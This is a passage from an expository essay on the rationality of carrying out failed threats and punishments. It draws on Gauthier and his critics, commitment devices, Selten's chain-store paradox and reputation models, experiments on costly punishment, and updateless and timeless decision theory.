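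Suppose the threatener in the running game faces ten targets, one after another. Without a policy of punishing, all ten would attack and it would end at −100. With the policy, nine refrain and the tenth attacks, and punishing the tenth leaves the threatener at −13. That is worse than if it had not threatened the tenth target, but far better than if it had never had the policy, so the punishment passes the test. If eight of the ten had attacked despite the policy, punishing all eight would bring the total to −104, and the policy would no longer justify the last punishment.

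This makes the rationality of punishing depend on how many other targets the agent has faced. A threatener with a single target should hold back after an attack, while one with the same payoffs and the same chance of success who has already deterred nine others should punish. Yet the second threatener keeps the benefits of deterring those nine whether or not it punishes the tenth. Gauthier can reply that his test compares whole courses of action, and that the threatener would not have had those benefits if it were an agent that drops its policy whenever enforcing it is against its interests. But the same reasoning applies to a threatener with a single target, which could not have made a sincere threat if it were going to drop it.

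The harm a policy can justify is also limited. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the threatener. No benefit from the rest of the policy could make up for that, so a rational agent would not carry out the threat and cannot sincerely make it. A rational agent therefore could not sincerely threaten mutual nuclear destruction, the kind of case that prompted much of the debate, even if the threat were almost certain to succeed.

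### MacIntosh's objections

Duncan MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's commitments do not last. In 1991 he defended Mark Vorobej's objection to Gauthier's 1984 theory. If a rational agent acts on whichever disposition is best to have, then before an attack it should be disposed to retaliate. After the attack, deterrence is no longer possible, and the best disposition is to hold back. So the agent should change its disposition and not retaliate. Its enemy can predict this, so the threat does not deter.

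Gauthier could reply that the agent should choose its disposition once, before the attack, and stick to it, because otherwise the threat would not work. MacIntosh calls this wishful thinking. A disposition that the agent would not later revise would be useful, but this gives the agent no reason to keep it once it stops being useful. If the agent physically cannot revise it, the disposition is like a doomsday machine in its head, and carrying out the threat is hardly a rational choice.

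*Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, an undated manuscript by MacIntosh, extends the objection to Gauthier's 1994 theory and to promises. Once you have helped with my harvest, the intention that would serve me best is to leave for Florida without helping you. Gauthier has a better answer here, because his 1994 test limits me to acts compatible with my promise, as long as I am doing better than if I had not made it. Which intention would be best to have now is irrelevant to that test. MacIntosh can still ask why I should follow this rule after you have helped me, since it was supposed to serve my aims and they have not changed.

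He also questions why the 1994 theory treats promises and threats so differently. Someone who keeps a promise gives up what she could have gained by breaking it, and a punisher makes the same kind of sacrifice. In the running game, keeping the promise sacrifices more than punishing does, 5 compared with 3. The promise-keeper is still better off than if she had never promised. But an agent that refuses to make a threat also gives up an excellent chance of preventing the attack.

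MacIntosh's most serious charge is that the 1994 theory has contradictory implications for what an agent should do. An agent might be able to prevent an attack by having itself brainwashed into wanting revenge. Under the theory, the agent should do this because it would make its life go better. But the brainwashing would also make the agent intend to retaliate, which is irrational under the theory, so MacIntosh concludes that the agent should also not do it.

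Gauthier can avoid the contradiction by saying that the agent cannot reach this intention by deliberating from its present desires, but may still have good reason to arrange the brainwashing. After the brainwashing, the agent would have different desires, and retaliating might serve those. But this reply brings Gauthier closer to Lewis and Parfit, who judge acquiring an intention separately from carrying it out.

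MacIntosh thinks that before making a threat, a rational agent that wants to minimise harm should change its desires so that it wants to retaliate, but only if the threat fails. After an attack, both retaliating and keeping its new desires would serve those desires, so it would have no reason to change back. But, like the vengeful leaders in Zagare's theory, this agent would be giving a warning rather than making a threat. It would also have to be able to change its desires at will.

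Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote. If an agent gives itself a desire to retaliate that conflicts with its other desires, retaliating is rational only in the minimal sense that it satisfies that one desire, without serving the agent's desires as a whole. MacIntosh would answer that the new desire is an exception built into the agent's ranking of outcomes, so after a failed threat the agent ranks retaliating highest overall. Retaliating may then be rational for the revised agent, but this does not show that it is rational for a threatener that still wants only to minimise harm.

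### Kroon's angry but rational agent

Frederick Kroon rejects Gauthier's 1994 claim that a rational agent cannot intend what she believes she will have no reason to do. He argues that a fully rational agent can intend to retaliate while knowing that retaliating would be irrational. He thinks Gauthier and Kavka overlook the role of emotion in forming an intention.

In Kroon's account, the agent imagines the enemy has attacked, despite her efforts to show how much she wants to avoid it. The thought makes her angry, and in the imagined situation she chooses revenge. She knows this would be a bad choice if the attack really happened. But her anger is a natural response to the destruction of what she cares about, and she has good reason to think she might act on it. Her enemies know this too. She can therefore deter them by keeping her weapons and making them easy to use, without changing her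 values or believing anything false.

Kroon says that a truly rational agent will not retaliate if the attack comes despite the threat. An agent who does retaliate acts irrationally, which Kroon attributes to bad luck. Another agent with the same character, whose threat happened to work, remains fully rational because she never faces the choice.

One objection is that people are bad at predicting what they would do. Someone watching a violent film may feel sure he would fight back, and be wrong. Kroon accepts that this makes some threats less credible, especially threats made on behalf of others. He thinks it was always a problem for the American promise to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons, since an attack on an ally might not make American leaders angry enough to retaliate. He expects anger to be a better guide when one's own country is attacked.

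Kavka and Gauthier could also reply that the agent does not intend to retaliate and only expects that anger may make her do so. Kroon would accept this if necessary, because that state of mind could still make her threat serious and effective. But Lewis had already listed fear of uncontrolled rage among the ways to deter an enemy without intending to retaliate. If that fear is what protects her, she has avoided the paradox and does not need to solve it. Anger also would not help much with the toxin puzzle, since few people would feel vengeful in that situation.

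### Acts, intentions and ways of deliberating

Lewis, Kavka and Parfit judge each act by what it would bring about from the moment of choice, and they treat forming an intention as another act with its own effects. In 1984, Gauthier instead judged the intention first and counted an act as rational if the intention behind it was rational. By 1994 he was judging ways of deliberating, and he counted an act as rational if the best way of deliberating led to it.

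But agents can judge a way of deliberating at different times. Before the target has chosen, a threatener who follows Gauthier's 1984 account can expect −0.65. One who follows his 1994 account cannot sincerely make a single threat, so the target attacks and the threatener gets −10. The 1994 account is better only once a threat has failed, because the threatener then avoids ending at −13. Gauthier acknowledged that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent's life will go best as judged from every point in time. He changed his mind about failed threats because he gave more weight to what the agent knows when it has to act, which was Lewis's starting point.

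## What can make an agent punish when it no longer pays?

A threatener that judges acts by their consequences will not punish an attack if it is free to choose, does not want revenge and has nobody left to influence. People who want others to believe their threats therefore try to change one of these conditions in advance. They can give up the choice, leave part of it to chance, make sure future opponents are watching, or rely on getting angry.

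### Giving up the choice

The most direct method is a mechanism that punishes without anyone having to decide. Slantchev says the target must be able to see the mechanism and the threatener must be unable to reverse it. A threatener who can switch it off after an attack still has to decide whether to punish. Such mechanisms are common in trade policy, where many countries have procedures that automatically impose tariffs when another country subsidises its exports to them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev similarly told the Americans that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin.

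The main danger is a false alarm. A warning system sensitive enough to detect a scattered attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. Suppose the threatener in the running game has a device that punishes every attack, but also goes off by mistake 2% of the time when the target refrains. The target still does better by refraining, since its expected payoff is −0.18 rather than −5. The mistakes lower the threatener's expected payoff by only 0.06. But if the punishment were a nuclear strike, a 2% chance of a mistake would be intolerable.

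The United States faced this problem when it kept many of its nuclear bombers in the air. In a crisis, the planes flew to points outside Soviet territory and were to turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made an accidental war less likely, but it also meant somebody would have to order the attack.

A threatener can instead delegate the decision to someone who would want to punish. Slantchev mentions serious proposals to give the Germans direct control of NATO nuclear weapons in Europe, on the grounds that they would be more willing than the Americans to use them against an invading Soviet army. But the target may not believe that the delegate is in charge, and a threatener who can dismiss the delegate after the attack still has the choice. An eager delegate might also punish a target that had done nothing. By Myerson's measure, this weakens deterrence because the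 target gains less by behaving well.

The American troops stationed in Western Europe during the Cold War were too few to defeat the Soviet army, but an invader would have had to kill many of them, and Slantchev thinks it highly unlikely that the United States would have accepted those deaths calmly. The president would still have had a choice, but the troops made it more likely that he would want to retaliate. This partly answers Kroon's worry that an attack on an ally might not make American leaders angry enough to do so.

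### Leaving something to chance

Punishment can deter without being certain. In the running game, a probability above 4/9 is enough. In the 1980s, the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Marc Kilgour modeled nuclear deterrence as a game in which each side commits to retaliating with some probability, and they worked out how high that probability has to be to deter.

Suppose the threatener commits to punishing each attack with probability one half. The target then expects −0.5 from attacking, so it refrains. If it attacks by accident, the threatener's expected payoff is −11.5, compared with −13 if punishment were certain. The threatener therefore loses less when the threat fails, but the threat is no more credible unless the threatener has a device that both makes the random choice and carries out the result.

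Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" works without a commitment device. Neither side in a nuclear crisis would start a war on purpose, but moving troops or stopping ships creates some risk that war will start anyway, through an accident or because someone loses control. Suppose the threatener would count war as a loss of 1,000 and letting the target keep some captured territory as a loss of 10, so it would never choose war over losing the territory. A step that carries a 0.5% risk of war has an expected loss of only 5, and is worth taking if it has a better than even chance of making the target withdraw. A threat to take that step is therefore credible, even though a threat to start a war is not.

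The target can reason in the same way and take risky steps of its own, and if neither side withdraws, the risks add up. The method also works only while the target can still change course. Once the target has done all the damage it can, risking a war is pointless, and so is starting one.

### Selten's chain store

Reputation is the most familiar reason for carrying out a failed threat. In *The chain store paradox*, Selten (1978) studied it using the example of a company that has branches in 20 towns and one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If one does, the chain store can either share the market or start a price war.

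| What happens in a town | Chain store gets | Competitor gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| The competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The competitor enters, the store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters, the store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

If all 20 competitors enter and the store always shares, it gets 40. It seems the store could do better by fighting the first few. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, considers a store that fights the first seven competitors and thereby frightens off the next nine. Those nine towns alone bring it 45. The store would still get more than 40 if it had to fight 11 competitors to keep the remaining nine out. If the competitors foresaw this, none would enter, and the store would get 100.

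Backward induction rules this out. In the last town, the store has no later competitor to frighten, so it shares the market and gets 2 instead of 0. The last competitor knows this and enters. In the 19th town, a price war would be worthwhile only if it kept the last competitor out, but that competitor will enter anyway, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Even if the store had fought every competitor so far, the next one would still expect it to share, and would enter.

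Selten accepted the logic but did not think people would behave this way. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, the working paper that preceded the article, Selten (1974) called the disagreement between plausible behaviour and game theory "disturbing" and suggested that explaining human behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

### A small doubt about the store

Two pairs of economists found in 1982 that the store and its competitors could be fully rational and still behave as Selten expected, provided the competitors were slightly unsure about the store. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assumed a small chance that the store was "strong", meaning that it preferred a price war to sharing. An ordinary store would lose 1 by fighting rather than sharing. In their main example, a competitor gets 0 if it stays out, gains 0.5 if it enters and the store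 shares, and loses 0.5 if it enters and the store fights.

The last competitor knows that an ordinary store will share, so it stays out only if it thinks the store is more likely than not to be strong. A smaller chance of a strong store is enough to deter earlier competitors, because an ordinary store might also fight them to protect its reputation.

| Competitors left, including the one deciding | It stays out if the chance that the store is strong is above |
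|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 |

Suppose 20 competitors initially think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the store is strong. The first 17 stay out. If one of the first 16 entered by mistake, even an ordinary store would certainly fight it. It would lose 1 by fighting, but sharing would prove that it was ordinary, and every later competitor would then enter.

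The 18th competitor does enter, since 1/10 is less than 1/8. An ordinary store now fights with probability 1/3. A strong store always fights, so the overall chance of a price war is 40%. After a price war, the next competitor raises its estimate of the chance that the store is strong from 1/10 to 1/4, and is then indifferent between entering and staying out. An ordinary store shares the market in the last town, whatever has happened before.

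Kreps and Wilson point out that a much smaller doubt, a chance of one in a thousand, is enough to keep a competitor out if more than ten towns are left.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, got a similar result without supposing that any store might profit directly from a price war. In their model, competitors think there is a small chance that the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. As this chance approaches zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the store can still deter competitors. Milgrom also noticed that competitors might stay out even if they all knew that the store was ordinary, as long as each was unsure whether the others knew, because the store may then fight to deter the others.

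Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used in the early 20th century to undercut new rivals. They admit it is hard to tell whether the companies did this to discourage later rivals, but a firm thinking of entering an industry with that history would probably expect a fight.

Trockel was not satisfied with these solutions, because Selten had stipulated that the competitors knew everything about the store. He proposed that the store could decide how to respond in each town before it knew whether the competitor would enter. The competitor would then be unsure what the store had decided, without doubting that the store was rational. But whenever the store decides, sharing is still at least as good for it as fighting in any single town. In Trockel's equilibrium, the competitors must expect the store to repeat its past behaviour, even in the last town. An ordinary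 store that could reconsider after an entry would share there.

### The limits of reputation

A price war in the third town can no longer change the third competitor's decision, but it may change the fourth's, so the waste argument does not apply. However, reputation gives a threatener no reason to punish its last target, or to punish in secret. Gauthier thinks a threatener that has already deterred nine targets should still punish the tenth, whereas the ordinary store in Kreps and Wilson's model would let the last competitor in.

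Reputation also depends on the threatener caring enough about the future. Suppose keeping a town to itself is worth 4 more to the store than sharing it, and a price war costs it 1. Kreps and Wilson calculate that an ordinary store will share the town as soon as anyone enters if it values the next town's profits at less than a fifth of the present town's.

The target may also have a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the store faces the same competitor repeatedly, and each side thinks the other might enjoy the fight. An ordinary competitor may keep entering, hoping the store will give way, while an ordinary store keeps fighting, hoping the competitor will stay out. Both lose money until one gives in. Punishing can be rational at each step, but the fight may last a long time and cost more than the market was worth.

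### Anger as a guarantee

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank proposed in the late 1980s that emotions can serve as commitment devices. An angry person wants to hit back even if he loses something by it, and someone who knows this has a reason not to provoke him. In the running game, if anger made seeing the attacker suffer worth 5 to the threatener, punishing would be worth its cost of 3. A potential attacker who could tell that the threatener would react this way would refrain.

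This works only if the target recognises the disposition. Frank emphasised facial expressions and other signs of emotion that are hard to fake. But the better these signs work, the more a calm person can gain by imitating them.

Anger can also arise when it does no good. Krasnow (2016) discusses the hypothesis that people punish strangers who mistreat others because humans evolved a psychology for deterring mistreatment of themselves. A mechanism that was useful on average where it evolved can produce apparently irrational behaviour in unusual situations. If anger has this origin, we would expect people to punish sometimes even when they know that punishment cannot deter anyone.

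### Paying to punish strangers

The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first tested in an experiment published in 1982. They divided 42 economics students into pairs. One student proposed how to split a sum of money, and the other could accept or leave both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the proposer could safely keep almost everything. Proposers offered 37% on average, and 32% when they played again a week later. Some of the students who received offers turned down money to punish a low offer. They might have been angry, disliked unequal outcomes, or treated the game as if they would bargain with the same person again.

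Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reduced the role of reputation in an experiment published in 2002. They put 240 students into groups of four, where each could contribute money, at a personal loss, to a project that benefited the whole group. After seeing what the others had given, a student could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another member. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. More than four in five students punished someone at least once, and contributions were higher when punishment was possible. The punishers could not benefit from punishing, but they could expect the people they punished to treat their next partners better.

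*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) removed that benefit as well, in a similar game with 132 people in the Boston area. Of these, 44 learned after each round how much others had punished them, while 88 learned only after ten rounds, so punishing them couldn't change how anyone behaved during those rounds. The second group still punished at least as often as the first, and contributed 60–65% of their money, compared with 35–45% in the first. Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that people contributed because they correctly expected others to punish those who gave little.

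The first group had only two sessions, so the higher contributions in the second may partly reflect who happened to take part. Still, contributions did not fall when people received no news of punishment.

### Punishment the target never discovers

The people in Boston eventually learned how much others had punished them, but *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested whether people would punish someone who would never find out. Its 111 punishers, all men, played 54 games in Zurich, each with different partners. In each game, the punisher and a bystander could entrust 5 francs each to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee could return half, a quarter or none of what he had received from one of the two. The punisher then got another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's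 payoff by twice as much.

In half the games, the trustee would receive a letter about any punishment. In the others, he would hear nothing, and he couldn't work out from his payment whether he had been punished because he didn't know how much money he had originally received. The punishers had to pass a quiz to show that they understood this.

They punished more when the trustee would find out, which suggests that they wanted to send a message. But even when he would not find out, they punished him more for returning nothing than for returning a fair share. They also punished more when the trustee had made the decision himself than when a computer had made it, so a dislike of unequal payoffs cannot fully explain the punishment. The same pattern appeared when the trustee had cheated the bystander, although the punishers spent less.

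When asked about their motives afterwards, the men rated deterrence 3.06 out of 5 on average and retribution 1.75. Their retribution ratings did not predict how much they spent on hidden punishment. People may therefore want revenge more than they realise or admit.

This is close to the earlier case of a threatener that secretly drains the target's bank account. It shows that some people will pay for a punishment that can influence nobody, but not that doing so is rational. If a man gets enough satisfaction from hurting a cheat to justify the price, even a causal decision theorist can approve, as she could of his buying a concert ticket. If he gets no such satisfaction, or regrets the punishment as soon as he calms down, the fact that many others do the same does not make it rational.

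### When a threat makes its maker angrier

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) suggest in *Credible Threats* how merely announcing a threat could make it credible. In one version of their game, the target can either share or grab. Sharing gives the target $7 and the threatener $13. If the target grabs, the threatener can accept, which gives the target $17 and the threatener $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

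In their model, a player's frustration is the difference between the payoff he expected and the best he can still get. A frustrated player values an outcome at

his own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money,

where θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt the other. A threatener who expected the target to grab has lost nothing he was counting on. His frustration is 0, and he accepts the $3. A threatener who expected to get $13 has a frustration of 10, so accepting is worth 3 − 170θ to him, while punishing is worth 0. He punishes if θ is greater than about 0.018. Someone who makes a threat and expects it to work will therefore be more frustrated if it fails, and more willing to carry it out.

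Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 participants. In half of the sessions, the threatener could send the target a written message. Targets shared 58% of the time in those sessions and 41% in the others. Slightly more than half of the messages contained threats. In the simpler of the two games, the results depended on the kind of message.

| Message | Target shared | Threatener punished after a grab |
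|---|---:|---:|
| A threat | 66% | 43% |
| Anything else | 46% | 18% |

The threateners chose their own messages, so some of the difference may be due to the sort of person who makes threats. Those who said they were more willing to punish unfair treatment sent more threats. But threats were still associated with more punishment when the analysis controlled for differences between individuals.

Most threateners whose threats failed did not carry them out. When messages were possible in the simpler game, targets put the chance of punishment at 60% on average, while threateners put their own chance of punishing at 45%. For a target that cares only about money, sharing is better if the chance of punishment is above 53% when punishing costs the threatener $1, and above 67% when it costs $5. Anger supported the threats, but these averages, which combine different versions and messages, suggest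 that the threats also worked partly because targets overestimated how often threateners would follow through.

### Does a readiness to punish pay?

Anger can deter people without benefiting the person who feels it. In a 2008 experiment by Anna Dreber and colleagues, 104 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an added option of paying to punish the other player. The option increased cooperation but did not raise average earnings, and the people who earned most punished least. They tended to respond to defection by defecting rather than by punishing.

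Some of the high earners may have had cooperative partners and little reason to punish. They could also respond to a defector more cheaply by not cooperating in the next round, an option that a threatener facing a single attack doesn't have. The experiment is therefore better evidence against punishing in long relationships than against being disposed to punish a one-off attack.

An experiment showing that angry people earn more overall would not settle what one of them should do after an attack if he could calm down before deciding.

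## Does punishment become rational if the agent chooses its policy before learning the facts?

A threatener who has calmed down after an attack, and has no later opponents to impress, can still ask which policy would have been best before the attack. In the running game, the best policy is "punish any attack", as long as the target can tell which policy it faces. Defenders of updateless decision theory think he should follow this policy even if he never adopted it beforehand, built no device to carry it out and made no promise. The standard argument for their view uses a puzzle about a coin.

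### A coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov published the puzzle on LessWrong in 2009 as *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

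Nesov removed the usual reasons for paying. You can't sign a contract beforehand to lose $1,000 if you refuse, because you hear of the game only after the toss. You will never meet Omega again. You also can't pay for the sake of another version of you who collects the money in a parallel universe, because Nesov supposes that the coin lands tails in nearly all of them.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* gives this calculation as the reason to pay. After the toss, paying only loses $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory therefore recommends refusing, as does evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Updateless decision theory recommends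 paying.

Intuitions vary with how the story is told. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the site, argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers. But then paying might earn money on the next toss, and the choice to pay would be no harder to explain than the chain store's early price wars.

A threatener whose threat has failed is in a similar position to someone asked for the $100. Punishing loses it 3 and gains it nothing in the world it is in. The policy of punishing benefits it in the worlds where the target foresaw punishment and refrained, which saves the threatener 10. The threatener's position is better in one respect, because a target that predicts well rarely attacks a punisher, so a punisher rarely has to punish, whereas Omega's coin lands tails half the time whatever you would do.

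### A table of responses

Wei Dai, a programmer who had discussed these problems with Nesov and Yudkowsky, turned the idea into a theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked readers to imagine being a computer program that receives a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and returns another string as its decision. The program keeps the probabilities it started with and chooses the response to this data that would be best across all the worlds it originally considered possible, including those in which it never receives the data. An ordinary decision-maker would instead use the data to work out which world it is in, then choose what is best there.

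The program has to detect an attack to punish it, but it uses that observation only to look up the right response. It still gives weight to worlds in which no attack took place.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out two versions of the theory, both by Dai. The earlier version chooses a response to one input at a time. The later one chooses a table of responses to every possible input, then looks up the input it has received. Deterrence illustrates why this matters. As Myerson pointed out, punishing attackers deters only if the threatener spares those who refrain. The value of the threatener's response to an attack depends on its response to good behaviour, so it makes sense to choose the two together.

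### How accurate must the target's forecast be?

Whether "punish any attack" is the better policy depends on how well the target can predict the threatener. Suppose the target forecasts whether the threatener would punish, and the forecast is right with probability *p*. The target refrains if it expects punishment and attacks otherwise.

The target correctly recognises a punisher with probability *p* and leaves it alone. With probability 1 − *p* it mistakes the punisher for someone harmless and attacks, and the punisher ends at −13. The punisher's expected payoff is therefore −13(1 − *p*). A threatener that never punishes loses 10 whenever the target sees through it, so it expects −10*p*. Punishing is the better policy if

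13(1 − *p*) < 10*p*,

which means that *p* must be greater than 13/23, or about 0.57.

| Chance that the forecast is right | Punisher expects | Non-punisher expects |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | −6.50 | −5.00 |
| 60% | −5.20 | −6.00 |
| 75% | −3.25 | −7.50 |
| 95% | −0.65 | −9.50 |
| 100% | 0 | −10.00 |

At 50% accuracy, the forecast carries no information. The target attacks half of all punishers and half of all non-punishers, and punishers lose an extra 3 each time they are attacked, without deterring any attacks. Here an updateless agent agrees with the waste argument. It doesn't value punishment for its own sake, so it has no reason to punish if its policy doesn't affect what targets do.

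The more punishing would hurt the threatener, the more accurate the forecast must be. If an attack lowers the threatener's payoff by *a* and punishing lowers it by a further *c*, then *p* must be greater than (*a* + *c*)/(2*a* + *c*). This is barely above one half when *c* is very small compared with *a*. But if punishing meant a war that left the threatener at −1,000 instead of −13, the forecast would have to be right more than 99% of the time. An updateless submarine commander would therefore not fire back merely because a policy of retaliation might have deterred the attack. If retaliating would end humanity, even a tiny chance that deterrence would fail could make the policy a bad one.

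Targets may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose they never mistake a non-punisher for a punisher, so bluffing never works. A non-punisher then gets −10 for certain, and punishing is the better policy as long as targets recognise more than 3 in 13 punishers. If instead targets are timid, and 90% of them refrain whoever they are facing, a punisher expects −1.3 and a non-punisher −1. Bluffing is then the better policy, even though 90% of targets expect punishment, because the same targets would refrain whether or not the threatener was willing to punish.

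### Hanson's example of the cheat

The economist Robin Hanson raised the problem of punishment before Dai published his theory. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (31 January 2008), Yudkowsky argued that people should give up a way of reasoning that consistently brings them bad results. Hanson thought this was just ordinary time inconsistency, in which an agent wants one thing in advance and another when the time comes. As a more familiar example, he said that we would like to commit to punishing people who hurt us, but once they have, we would rather save ourselves the effort. Yudkowsky replied that an agent able to modify itself would make itself stop wanting to save the effort.

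A causal decision theorist could agree with that reply, since modifying oneself before an attack is like pressing the button that makes punishment automatic. But under updateless decision theory, an agent should punish even if it never had the chance to modify itself.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2009, in a LessWrong discussion of whether agents should update on evidence at all. Defenders of the new theories told him they had removed time inconsistency from single-agent problems. He found this odd, because the usual examples in game theory involve several agents. When one defender claimed to have solved those as well, Hanson proposed a two-stage game with the same structure as the running example, in which a player who has been cheated decides whether to punish the cheat even though doing so lowers their own payoff.

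Dai answered that the inconsistency arises because the victim updates on having been cheated and treats it as fixed. If the other player can predict the victim accurately, the victim should reason that deciding to punish makes it more likely that the other player foresaw punishment, and so less likely that he cheated.

But he admitted that this did not fully solve the problem, since the cheat can reason in the same way. The cheat can resolve to cheat whatever he predicts the victim will do, expecting the victim to foresee this and realise that punishing is pointless. If the victim does foresee this, its best policy is never to punish. But if the cheat foresees that the victim is resolved to punish, his best policy is not to cheat. Each player therefore does best when the other adapts to its policy.

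Another participant pointed out that these were the game's familiar Nash equilibria, and that there was a third kind, in which the victim punishes only some of the time but often enough to deter cheating. Subgame perfection would normally leave only the equilibrium with cheating. Dai conceded that he had used the wrong terms. The difficulty, he said, was that backward induction no longer seemed reasonable for updateless agents, and it was unclear what could replace it in narrowing down the possible outcomes.

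So updateless decision theory makes the peaceful outcome possible again but doesn't guarantee it. The calculation with *p* doesn't settle which outcome will happen either, because it assumes that the target forecasts the threatener's policy and adapts to it, while the threatener does not adapt to the target's. Later writers have tried to work out which of two such agents should yield.

The same discussion included a defence of the classical view. If players can observe only each other's actions, a threat proves very little. Someone may tap a baseball bat and talk about the people he has beaten up, but if such talk works, a man who would never use the bat has reason to try it too. This agrees with the calculation above, because a target that learns nothing from threats can predict the threatener's decision no better than chance. The classical theorist and the updateless agent disagree only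 if the target has some insight into how the threatener will decide.

### Why a timeless agent may let the cheat go

Yudkowsky had been developing his own theory, which he summed up in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* as choosing as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you are carrying out. If Omega predicts you by running the same computation, your decision also determines its prediction. A timeless agent therefore takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, as an updateless agent does. But unlike an updateless agent, it updates on what it observes, so the two can act differently after a failed threat.

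Yudkowsky said his timeless decision theory could handle Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. When they reach the town, he has nothing more to gain by paying. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's theory pays anyway, because it reasons that if it were not going to pay, the driver would have left it in the desert.

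In response to Hanson's game, Yudkowsky said that an updateless agent would punish the cheat, making the same decision before and after the cheating. His own theory had difficulty with this case. The victim had believed that the other player would not cheat if he was going to be punished. The cheating suggests that this belief was wrong, and a victim who updates on this may have no motive left to punish.

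The hitchhiker does not have this difficulty because getting the ride is what he would expect if the driver had correctly predicted that he would pay. Yudkowsky's theory, like Gauthier's 1994 theory, therefore treats a successful promise differently from a failed threat, because the failure is new information. Gauthier defended this result, but Yudkowsky considered it a limitation of his own theory. He acknowledged in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of the theory's open problems.

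### An attack that should have been impossible

Yudkowsky then had doubts about the updateless agent as well. Suppose the threatener is certain that the target predicts it perfectly and never attacks a punisher. If the target attacks, the threatener could conclude that being a punisher in this situation would require something logically impossible. It is then unclear how the threatener should interpret the attack, or whether it would still punish.

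One participant in the discussion answered that the threatener should never have been so certain that its threat would work. If it always allowed some chance that the target would attack despite expecting punishment, then an attack is bad luck that it had already taken into account. With *p* at 0.95, a punisher expects an attack one time in 20. The participant added that an updateless agent will not punish if it predicts that a policy of punishing would lead to an even worse outcome. Allowing for uncertainty is a good enough answer for any realistic target, but it does not explain how to reason about a perfect predictor.

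An attacked threatener might also be a simulation that the target is running to predict what the real threatener would do. LessWrong contributors have made this suggestion about Omega, and it would give even a causal decision theorist a reason to punish. Suppose the threatener assigns probability *s* to being the simulation. If it is, punishing will make the real target refrain and leave the real threatener 10 better off. If it isn't, punishing will leave it 3 worse off. Punishing is therefore worthwhile if 10*s* is greater than 3(1 − *s*), which means *s* is above about 23%. But the simulated threatener would have to care what happens to the real one. The suggestion also doesn't apply to a target that judges people by their faces or past behaviour, since it doesn't run a simulation.

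Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed these ideas into functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published referee's report on their article, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more general objection, that they don't explain how to reason from mathematically false suppositions. To evaluate an option, their agent has to suppose that the function returns a certain output. For every option except the one it will actually choose, that supposition is false, much like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13.

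The objection matters for deterrence because the case for punishing depends on a claim of this kind. A threatener that will hold back has to work out what the target would have done if the same decision procedure had led to punishment. There may be a plausible answer if the target examined the procedure, but if it relied only on a vague impression of the threatener's character, it is much harder to say whether the target would have predicted something different.

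### Helping worlds that are not actual

Even if a threatener could answer all these questions, it would still know that it had been attacked. It would be giving up 3 for a policy that benefits it only in worlds it knows are not actual. This is the main objection to updateless decision theory, and it seems stronger as the sacrifice grows. One LessWrong contributor asked readers to imagine that Omega wanted to cut off their hand instead of taking some money, because it would have saved their life if the coin had landed the other way. It is unclear why someone should give up a hand because of a commitment he would have made but didn't.

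Schwarz accepts that it can be right to commit oneself in advance, but he denies that this settles what to do when one is free to choose and has made no commitment. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he says that an agent should do as well as it can in its present situation and treat its own future acts like those of another agent. On this view, a threatener that wants its later self to punish is like a general who wants a reluctant subordinate to fire. The general may have good reason to make it impossible for the subordinate to refuse, but that does not give the subordinate a reason to fire if he is still free to refuse.

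People often reply that a policy of paying Omega, or of punishing, does better on average. The critic who gave the example of the hand called this circular, because the average includes the worlds whose relevance is in dispute. His opponent answered that people study decision theory ahead of time to guide their later choices. Someone considering the puzzle now doesn't know how the coin will land, and can see that paying is the better policy.

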